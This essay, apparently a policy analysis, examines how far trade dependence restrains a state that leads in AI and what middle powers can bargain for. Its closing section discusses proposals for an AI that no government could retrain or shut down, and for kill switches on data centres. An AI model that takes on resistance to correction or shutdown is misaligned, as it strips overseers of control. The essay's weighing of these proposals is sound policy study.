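| Last | Advanced chip fabrication and EUV machines | The design of thousands of parts at the same time | Physical experiments and know-how that only the makers have |

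The United States could replace imported chips sooner, relative to other imports, if it took over TSMC's plants in Arizona. EUV machines would probably still be the last imports it replaced. Robots would make them easier to assemble, but few of the difficulties in making them are in assembly.

The imports in the first row give partners the least leverage because many countries sell them. Total imports might therefore fall a long way before the leader stopped depending on any important chokepoint. Garment makers in Bangladesh and Vietnam would lose their American customers years before American chipmakers could do without ASML. A government that judged its independence by the trade figures would overestimate it.

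Some minerals do not fit the order. The dysprosium in rare-earth magnets comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Binder's series estimates that an automated economy could get enough by mining ordinary rare-earth ores in much larger amounts and storing or discarding 50 to 100 times as much unwanted material. Iridium, a platinum-group metal used in some equipment for making hydrogen, is scarcer. The world produces only seven or eight tonnes a year, and most platinum-group metals come from deposits in South Africa, Russia and Zimbabwe. Automation could not create such deposits elsewhere, so the leader would have to stockpile iridium or use equipment that does not need it.

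## Whether the gains from an AI lead exceed the cost of losing trade

A leading state could afford to break with its partners well before it had replaced its last import. It would only need to expect more from the break than it stood to lose. Trade therefore restrains the leader while

L × T + M > p × G

L is the yearly loss just after trade is cut off and T is the time needed to replace that trade, so the exit cost is roughly L × T. It equals L × T if the full loss lasts until a replacement comes into use, and half that if the loss falls steadily to zero over that time. M covers other losses, such as those from military retaliation. G is what the leader would gain if coercion succeeded, and p is its estimate of the chance of success.

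Suppose a cut-off costs the leader 10% of its output a year. With a substitution time of ten years, the exit cost is a full year's output. With a substitution time of one year, it is 10% of a year's output, or about five weeks' worth. If the leader is certain of a gain worth 5% of output a year for ten years (50% of a year's output in total) and faces no other costs, it holds back in the first case and goes ahead in the second. The gain equals the exit cost when the substitution time is five years. The leader would still be buying from its partners then, and a cut-off would initially hurt as much as it would with a longer substitution time.

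### What losing trade would cost

Economists value imports much as they would value a new product, by estimating what buyers would pay to avoid losing it. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that many trade models lead to the same formula for the income a country would lose by ending all trade:

loss = 1 − s^(1/e)

Here s is the share of spending that goes to domestically produced goods. The trade elasticity, e, is roughly the percentage by which imports fall, relative to domestic goods, when importing becomes 1% more expensive. A country loses little without trade if it imports little or can easily replace imports with its own products.

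About 8 cents of every dollar spent in the United States, by companies as well as households, goes on imports, so s is 0.92. *The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018) puts the American loss at 1.7%, using an elasticity of 5, the median in published studies. The formula gives 0.7% at an elasticity of 12 and 4.1% at an elasticity of 2. Arkolakis and colleagues had estimated 0.7 to 1.4% from data for 2000. The loss for Belgium, which imports far more, is 7.7%.

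Using a single elasticity for all imports understates the cost of losing those that are hardest to replace. When economists model industries separately, the estimated American loss rises to 4.4% of GDP, and when they also count the imported parts that domestic producers use, it reaches 8.3%. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare consider a range of 2 to 8% plausible.

These figures describe a country that has finished adjusting, so they are better read as a lower bound on L than as an estimate of it. Workers and machines cannot change industries overnight, and buyers have fewer alternatives at first. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare expect the losses from a sudden end to trade to start high and then decline. Direct evidence is scarce because countries like the United States almost never stop trading altogether. Thomas Jefferson's embargo in the early nineteenth century is a rare exception.

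Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, estimate the short-run losses if two countries stopped trading with each other. Their model covers 80 economies and 50 industries, with prices fixed and 30% of the displaced trade finding no new buyer or seller. If the United States and China stopped trading, China would lose 1.4% of its economic activity and the United States 0.6%. If the United States and Canada did, Canada would lose 9.3% and the United States 1.0%. The United States is less vulnerable than its partner in all 79 of its trading relationships, and China is in all but the one with the United States. On these figures, no single partner could restrain either country through the volume of its trade alone.

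But the model treats suppliers in the same industry as interchangeable, so a chipmaker that lost ASML could, in effect, use another company's machines. The trade formula has a similar weakness, since it assumes the same elasticity however little trade is left. If every American import were so hard to replace that the elasticity was 0.5, the formula would give a loss of 15%, and at 0.2 it would give 34%. Most imports are much easier to replace, but a few inputs to chipmaking, such as lithography machines, are that hard to replace.

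The table converts some of these losses into exit costs. The last row uses an illustration by Forethought, in which a country's output falls to a third of its previous level when it suddenly stops trading after AGI. The figure is a guess at the scale of the damage and isn't based on a model.

| What the United States loses | First-year loss | Exit cost if T is one year | Exit cost if T is ten years |
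|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with China only | 0.6% | 0.6% of a year's output | 6% |
| All trade, standard formula | 1.7% | 1.7% | 17% |
| All trade, counting supply chains | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83% |
| All trade, suddenly, after AGI | 67% | 67% | 670% |

The uncertainty about L is therefore at least as large as the uncertainty about T. A government that relied on the standard trade estimates would expect to lose little by breaking with its partners, but its losses could be larger if its chip plants stopped.

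### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The gain is even harder to estimate. Concessions on tariffs or territory might be worth a few per cent of output a year. Forethought considers a much larger gain, in which the leader grows, without attacking anyone, until it produces nearly everything the world makes.

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, so a country eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. In an industrial explosion, growth may instead speed up as the economy gets bigger. Forethought represents this as

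Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so the larger economy grows faster and its lead widens. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and a trading bloc of all other countries produces 40, and the leader starts by growing at 10% a year.

| Year | Leader | Everyone else | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
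| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 8 | 300 | 86 | 78% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |

The formula reaches infinity in year ten, which no economy can do, so only the shape of the path is informative. It also works against a leader that starts with less than half of world output. The United States produces about 25%, and if the other 75% traded freely with one another and had the same technology, they would outgrow it. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Until the leader passes half, it needs allies to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

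Forethought considers two ways the leader could stop trading. In a sudden break, every country's output might fall to a third, so the leader's share of world output would stay the same, at more than half. Forethought thinks the damage might pass quickly, but its own equation suggests that this depends on how fast the economy was already growing. In that equation, a country that loses two thirds of its output also has its growth rate cut by two thirds. It would need 20 years to recover if it had been growing at 10% a year, or two years if it had been growing at 100%. Recovery would probably be faster in practice, since the country would be relearning things that others already knew how to do.

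In a gradual break, the leader replaces one import after another. Its output keeps growing, though more slowly than with full trade. Forethought finds this especially plausible. L is then never large on any single day, and partners have no obvious moment to treat as a breach. The leader might not have to stop trading at all, because if everyone knows that it could manage alone, it can demand terms of trade that let it keep pulling ahead.

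### Keeping technology from spreading

Forethought's main doubt about its own argument is that other countries can copy what the leader invents. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a single graph of how performance rose with computing power, made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign developers can train their models on the answers of any AI they can buy access to, and engineers can take robots apart to copy their designs.

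To stop this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales by companies that compete for foreign customers. That would make the United States poorer in absolute terms while raising its share of the world economy. Many Americans would also oppose excluding other democracies in order to dominate them. Forethought thinks such a large, coordinated effort is more likely if a small group has seized power, or if the United States and its allies act together against authoritarian countries. The allies would have some reason to hesitate, because a group with just over half of world output could outgrow the rest and then split, with its stronger members doing the same to the weaker ones.

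In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and asks whether some countries will again pull far ahead of others. The administration intends to achieve dominance partly by exporting American technology, which would give the United States more foreign customers to lose.

A country that was briefly far ahead in AI could make its lead permanent by taking something that others could not copy. For example, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and the country might claim most of the rest by building in space. Forethought leaves open whether the first to arrive could keep the others out.

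### When an early lead lasts

Copying might erode a lead faster than the leader could extend it. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models this as a contest between a leading bloc and a following one. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, which generates experience that improves the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower catches up by imitating the leader.

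When hardware is plentiful, and AI does not directly speed up its own improvement, a lead grows by itself if

β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

where β is the effect of wider use on quality, ρ is the effect of quality on use, and the two λs are the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise shrink. If both gaps shrink by 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. Effects of 0.3 each (0.09) would make the lead grow, and effects of 0.1 each (0.01) would let it fade.

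Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The follower caught up in about 20% of all runs. The leader became at least 100 times richer within 20 years in 39 to 62% of all runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In the remaining runs, the lead kept growing but averaged only about 30% after 20 years.

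These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for how much AI directly speeds up its own improvement. Sytsma drew the values evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so the effect was positive in about five runs out of eight. Roughly three quarters of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others. As a result, 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap had a positive effect. A reader who thinks self-improvement unlikely would therefore expect early leads to fade or stay small much more often than the headline figures suggest. AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so the possibility deserves weight, but this is only limited evidence that a lead would keep compounding for 20 years.

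The two blocs in the model do not trade goods, and each pays for its hardware out of its own income, so the simulations help estimate G but not L. In one test, the follower restricted the leader's access to computing power and supplies once the leader was five times richer. Medium-strength restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of cases when AI was not improving itself, but in only 6% when it was. A real American leader would depend on Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines, so a cut-off by its partners might do more harm than in the model.

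### Why a leader might trade more

AI could also raise the cost of losing trade, because much of its value would come from work done in foreign factories. Forethought gives the example of American AI telling German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have.

Suppose the leader has 25 factories, other countries have 75, and each factory needs one unit of AI to run at its best. A leader whose AI can run only 25 factories loses nothing by keeping it at home. Once its AI can run 100, a break with its partners would idle three quarters of it. If robots then doubled the number of factories at home every year, the leader could use all its AI domestically within two years, and would lose about 90% of a year's full output in the meantime. If home factories grew by 5% a year instead, it would need 28 years and lose about 13 years' full output. On these assumptions, trade restrains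 a leader most strongly when it has more AI than its own factories can use and its robots cannot yet build more factories.

How much trade restrains the leader also depends on who receives the gains. If one American company controlled the best AI, it could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the profit from the German factories, so the United States would lose a great deal if trade ended. If several companies competed for the work, the factory owners might keep most of the gain, and a break would hurt Germany more. Competition between AI companies would spread the technology to partners but leave the United States with less to lose from ending trade with them.

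The new robots, and the robots they built, would start work in Germany. Forethought thinks this could permanently keep much of the world's industry outside the leading state. A leading state that wanted independence would then have to hold back its AI early, when foreign factories were most valuable to it.

### War and doubt about the lead

Forethought sets military intervention aside, but a government deciding whether to break with a partner would have to consider it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the break leads to a war that costs three years' output. That adds 30% of a year's output to the left-hand side of the condition, which is three times the cost of exit if exit reduces output by 10% for one year. If the partner were a nuclear-armed rival such as China, this cost would remain after the leader stopped needing imports, unless the leader also found a defence. The cost would be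 small for a break with most middle powers, which have no nuclear weapons, so trade is a larger part of their ability to restrain the leader.

The two kinds of cost affect each other. In *The Fragmentation Paradox*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) model a dispute in which neither government knows how much the other would suffer in a war. The side with more to lose makes concessions to keep the peace. They estimate that China's concessions in the mid-1990s were worth 0.2% of American consumption, and that these had disappeared by 2015 as the United States came to depend more on Chinese goods. Tariffs that reduced this dependence would improve the American bargaining position, but would also make war more likely, because both sides would have less reason to settle. They calculate that the best American tariff on Chinese goods is 13% if only peacetime consumption is considered, and 8% if the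 risk of war is included. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) apply the model to Ukraine, which cut back its trade with Russia after losing Crimea in 2014. They find that this reduced Ukraine's economic exposure to a war and made a full-scale war more likely.

Doubt about the lead affects p. In the first example, a leader with a one-year substitution time could gain 50% of a year's output at an exit cost of 10%. If it thought its lead had only an even chance of lasting, the expected gain would fall to 25%, and it would hold back once the 30% risk of war was added to the exit cost. But a leader that ignored the risk of war and believed it could win the kind of dominance Forethought describes, worth perhaps 50 years' output, would accept an exit cost of a full year's output for any chance of success above 2%, so no plausible loss of trade would restrain it.

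Partners cannot observe that belief, and the leader cannot be sure how long replacing an import would take until it has tried. Both sides also have reason to bluff. A leader might insist that it could replace Dutch machines in two years, and the Dutch might insist that they could do without American AI. If each disbelieved the other, they could end up in a cut-off that neither wanted.

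## What partners can do while their leverage lasts

Partners that expect their leverage to shrink have a reason to bargain early, and the leader has a reason to delay. In the earlier invented example, a cut-off costs the leader $200 billion a year at first and fades over five years, for an exit cost of $500 billion. The leader should be willing to concede up to that much to avoid it. If it starts building the factories now and draws out the talks for two years while its partners keep supplying it, a cut-off would then cost $120 billion a year at first and fade over three years, for a total of $180 billion. The delay would reduce the most the leader should concede by nearly two thirds.

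Even an early agreement may not last. Suppose the leader promises ten years' access to its frontier models, and keeping the promise costs it $60 billion a year in computing power that it could use at home. The leader gains by keeping the promise only while a cut-off would cost it more than that, which is for the first three and a half years. Partners therefore need payment that they can collect early, or a penalty that will still deter the leader once the factories are open.

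### Data centres in exchange for models

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has discussed on the podcast High Variance why middle powers may have only a few years to act. In *Cut Off* (2026), he proposes that they offer American AI companies sites for data centres and cheap electricity, both of which the companies are short of. In return, a company would guarantee the host country access to its frontier models. If the company broke the contract, the host could stop supplying the power, and the company would lose its investment in the building.

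In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, Leicht suggested that a country able to provide a gigawatt of power for data centres within one to two years could ask for access to the same models as the American market. Leicht would rather countries made such deals with companies than with Washington, which tends to bring in unrelated disputes. In December 2025, for example, American officials raised food safety standards in talks over a technology agreement with Britain. Companies that had invested in foreign data centres would also have a reason to lobby against export restrictions.

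This plan needs no coalition, because one country can sign a contract alone. Its weakness is that the American government can overrule the company, as it did with the June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models. Leicht replies that the order did not put foreigners at a disadvantage, since Americans lost the models too. But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that Americans lost them only because Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time. A company that could check would have kept its American customers and broken its contracts abroad. Leicht also accepts that data centres would not be enough to secure the most sensitive models. For those, foreign companies and agencies would have to meet security standards that Washington would probably set, including limits on ties to China.

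The host would have leverage over the company only while computing power was scarce. If robots could quickly build data centres and power plants in the United States, a site in Norway would be worth much less. The host would still have the building, the grid connection and, if it chose to seize them, chips that could run other models. That is more than a partner keeps when a foreign buyer stops needing its exports, but the chips would be out of date within a few years.

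### Owning the factories that AI needs

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht also wants middle powers to own physical bottlenecks. Leicht thinks the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could simply expand their positions in the chip supply chain. Others could specialise in turning AI's designs into products, for example through German, Italian and Japanese manufacturing or Indian drug production. Chatham House, the British think tank, similarly advises middle powers to become indispensable in one segment of the supply chain.

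Partner governments would have to stop the owners of important manufacturers from selling too early. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht imagines an American investor offering a few billion dollars for a manufacturer that seems to be worth a few hundred million. The family that owns it would be delighted, but the country would lose an asset that might have given it a stake in the AI economy for decades. Leicht therefore recommends screening foreign takeovers.

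Leicht describes a factory full of sensors that report every step of production to an American model so that the model can improve the process. This would make the factory more useful to the leader, but the sensors would also record some of the unwritten know-how that protects a specialised manufacturer, so the leader might learn to do without the factory. Brookings suggests a partial remedy called federated training, in which models learn from factory data without the raw data leaving the plant, though some of what the model learned would still leave with it.

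Leicht does not claim that any of these positions would be permanent. They give a country money and time to find its next speciality. This is a reasonable aim if AI takes decades to transform industry. But if automated factories doubled in number every year, a country might lose one speciality before it had developed another.

### Chips for access, with China as the alternative

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's proposal to exchange chips for frontier models, backs it with a stronger threat. The middle powers would sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refused them models good enough for their national security. Davidson wants them to build a relationship with China beforehand, because Washington would ignore a threat they weren't prepared to carry out. He acknowledges that the idea is far outside what governments now consider acceptable.

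The threat works because the United States is racing China. Delay is a good tactic for the leader only if it has time, and a government that fears losing to China cannot let talks drag on for two years. The threat would therefore stop working once the American lead was secure, perhaps before American factories could replace Dutch machines or Korean memory.

Few of the countries with the most leverage over the United States could make this threat. Taiwan can hardly offer its best chips to China, which claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea depend on American forces. That leaves mainly the Netherlands and Germany, whose companies build the lithography machines and their optics. *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, by the Dutch commentator Boekestijn (2026), proposes such a bargain. Europe would get guaranteed access to the best American models and chips, and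 the United States would keep its access to ASML's machines, including maintenance and upgrades. If Washington refused, Europe would talk secretly to Xi Jinping about trading some less advanced machines for rare earths.

Boekestijn writes as if the June order were still in force, although it lasted only 18 days, but the obstacles he lists are real. In his view, refusing to supply AI models does not meet the EU's legal definition of economic coercion, so the Anti-Coercion Instrument would not apply. Dutch export law provides no basis for commercial retaliation either. A government that had to change the law first would give Washington months of warning. Washington could also respond by cutting off the supply of light sources that ASML makes in San Diego.

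ASML's experience so far is discouraging. The blogger guywj argues in *The Future's Not Set* that the company has given the Netherlands almost no leverage and has attracted American pressure instead, because the United States can retaliate through security, finance and trade. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would force allies to match American restrictions on China or face unilateral ones, and would probably cover the sale and servicing of ASML's older machines. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reports that the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026 while lobbying against the bill. In November its trade minister told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill, and would consider EU countermeasures if it passed. Bloomberg and Reuters reported these statements, which appear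 in Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper. The Dutch government has not publicly threatened to withhold machines from American chipmakers, so its record is better evidence of its unwillingness to do so than of what withholding them would achieve.

Turning to China would also replace one dependence with another. China has already used its minerals to pressure its customers, and every machine ASML sold there would help Chinese engineers learn to build their own. Europe would then lose its leverage over Beijing, as it had over Washington. In *Import Imperatives* (2026), Leicht considers the United States the better partner despite the recent turmoil.

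Partners could make the milder threat of buying Chinese models without selling China any equipment. ORF Middle East, a think tank, judges that Chinese open-weight models are good enough for most business tasks and cost a fraction of what American models do. Carrying out the threat would be inexpensive and would take some customers from American companies, but it would not interrupt those companies' supply of chips.

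Washington is already trying to discourage countries from dealing with both sides. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters, that would tell 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft followed Kazakhstan's decision to join both Pax Silica and a rival Chinese organisation. Reuters could not establish when, or in what form, Washington would send it. Brookings observes that the draft objects to "duplicative initiatives" without naming China, so Washington could also use it against a coalition of middle powers.

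### Holding a coalition together

A country acting alone is an easy target for retaliation, so guywj proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints and bargain together for access. The pool might include Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise.

Leicht (2026) would use a similar pool to protect a more ambitious project. *The Moonshot* estimates that a coalition could build its own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, including some three million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class. If Washington blocked the sale of those chips, the coalition would restrict exports of lithography machines, raw materials and perhaps memory. Leicht's "coercion shield" is aimed at Nvidia as much as at the government, since Nvidia would lose both a customer and its supplies and could put its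 case to the president. Washington would only have to keep allowing a sale that an American company wanted to make. Leicht expects many American officials to doubt that the project could succeed and therefore to tolerate it.

If the partners built their own frontier model, they would still have it after their leverage was gone. But they would have to use that leverage to protect the project, leaving little to bargain with if it failed. They would also remain partly dependent, because they would still need new American chips to keep up.

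The United States could break up either coalition by making one member a better offer. Leicht gives the example of Britain, which might accept large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. He expects that Britain, Japan and South Korea would not reliably join, leaving the EU, Canada and Australia as the most likely founders. This would badly weaken the threat, because without Korean memory the coalition could only withhold ASML's machines. That would take effect more slowly, so the United States would have time to retaliate before it suffered much.

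To deter defection, Leicht would require members to commit most of their money and other resources at the start, with no way to take them back. Brookings would make access to shared computers and government contracts depend on continued contributions. Both measures give members more to lose by leaving, but neither protects them from losing American military support. Concern about that support also made European governments cautious over Greenland.

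Brookings opposes any use of supply positions to apply pressure, because it expects this to provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. In response, Washington could attach conditions to exports of AI chips, restrict the use of American cloud services, or exploit its security relationships. Brookings would instead have middle powers buy AI together for hospitals, power grids and defence, where control matters more than price. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so even a small share would provide a large market. Joint buying would be less provocative and would build lasting capacity, but it might not win access to frontier models.

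Partners could also prepare for a cut-off. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* recommends an agreement modelled on the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold emergency oil reserves and act together when supplies fail. Leicht points out that the main difference is that nobody can stockpile AI's work. Governments could stockpile accelerators, as Brookings suggests, and store copies of open-weight models. Having this weaker substitute ready would make it easier to refuse American demands.

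All these plans take time, and Leicht thinks delay raises the price of a frontier project. It was $500 billion in June 2026, and he guessed that six months would add at least $100 billion as chips became scarcer and American laboratories pulled further ahead. By the time governments had agreed to pay $600 billion, he said, the project might need $1 trillion.

### Keeping production spread across countries

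Pham and Scholten address their advice mainly to Washington. They want it to spread production among friendly countries ("friendshoring") and stop trying to bring the whole supply chain home. They would also limit export controls to technologies with direct military uses, set expiry dates for them and say what China would have to do to have them lifted.

Partners could apply the same rule to their own threats. If the Netherlands suspended ASML's deliveries until Washington restored access to a particular model, American investors would hesitate to spend billions on a rival, because the suspension might end the next month. Repeated suspensions would remove that hesitation. Even one would probably lead Washington to subsidise a replacement, as China's magnet controls led it to guarantee prices for an American producer. A chokepoint is therefore most useful while its owner can threaten to use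 it without carrying out the threat.

The harder part of the advice is that the leader would have to choose to remain dependent. Pham and Scholten recognise that each government has good reasons to seek self-sufficiency, even though these efforts together make war more likely. Their argument that dependence protects Taiwan also assumes that the danger of war over the island is spread over many years. They accept that someone who expected war soon might prefer to protect the American technological lead.

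Friendshoring could make the restraint last longer, especially if partners persuaded their own companies to expand at home as well as in Arizona. But the case for importing would weaken as automation made domestic production cheaper. An American government that kept buying abroad to preserve good relations would then be paying extra to limit its own freedom of action, and a later government could end those purchases.

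### Commitments that would outlast the trade

A treaty that partners can enforce only by withholding trade would stop restraining the leader once it could make the goods itself. The treaty would still be in force, but the partners would have nothing left to withhold. Renewing it every few years would not help, because their bargaining position would be weaker each time.

Davidson accepts that trade leverage may disappear, but argues that partners should use it while they have it to obtain commitments that do not depend on it. One suggestion, which he credits to the AI Futures Project, is to give allies kill switches that could destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew the allies' access to AI. This penalty would grow as the American economy came to rely more on AI, whereas the penalty of losing imports would shrink.

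This would be very hard for any American government to accept. A false alarm or a hacker could wreck much of the economy, and the United States might treat using a switch as an act of war. An ally without nuclear weapons might not dare to use it. Washington could also build data centres that its allies did not know about. Davidson expects such an arrangement to be possible only after governments recognise how much power AI will bring.

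Davidson's more ambitious proposal is that the United States should design superintelligence to refuse to help it crush other countries. The United States could still outgrow everyone else, but its AI would not attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson thinks Washington might agree because it has little wish to rule other countries. In return, its allies would keep cooperating economically and would not attack its data centres. He also suggests designing the AI to guarantee those allies equal access to frontier models.

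Davidson raises the main objection himself. The commitment would be binding only if no American government could retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one without the restriction, or use the army against the data centres that ran it. The United States would have to hand over military and political power to AI permanently, which might seem insane to most Americans. To verify the commitment, foreign inspectors would have to judge whether people could ever regain control of the AI, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war. Examining how engineers had trained it would not be enough. A mistake in the AI's design would also be permanent.

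He thinks a gradual transfer of control is more realistic, with no clear moment when it becomes irreversible. The promise would then be least reliable in the early years, when a government could still change the AI's instructions. Partners would have to keep enough other leverage to cover that period.

Partners could start with smaller demands. Davidson suggests that they press the United States to disclose the rules it sets for powerful models in government use, and argue that military AI should obey international law. A president could reverse either concession, so neither would bind the United States after its dependence had ended. But if partners could inspect the models regularly, they might discover a change while they could still withhold chips or machines. They would have to secure these inspections before American factories could replace those supplies.
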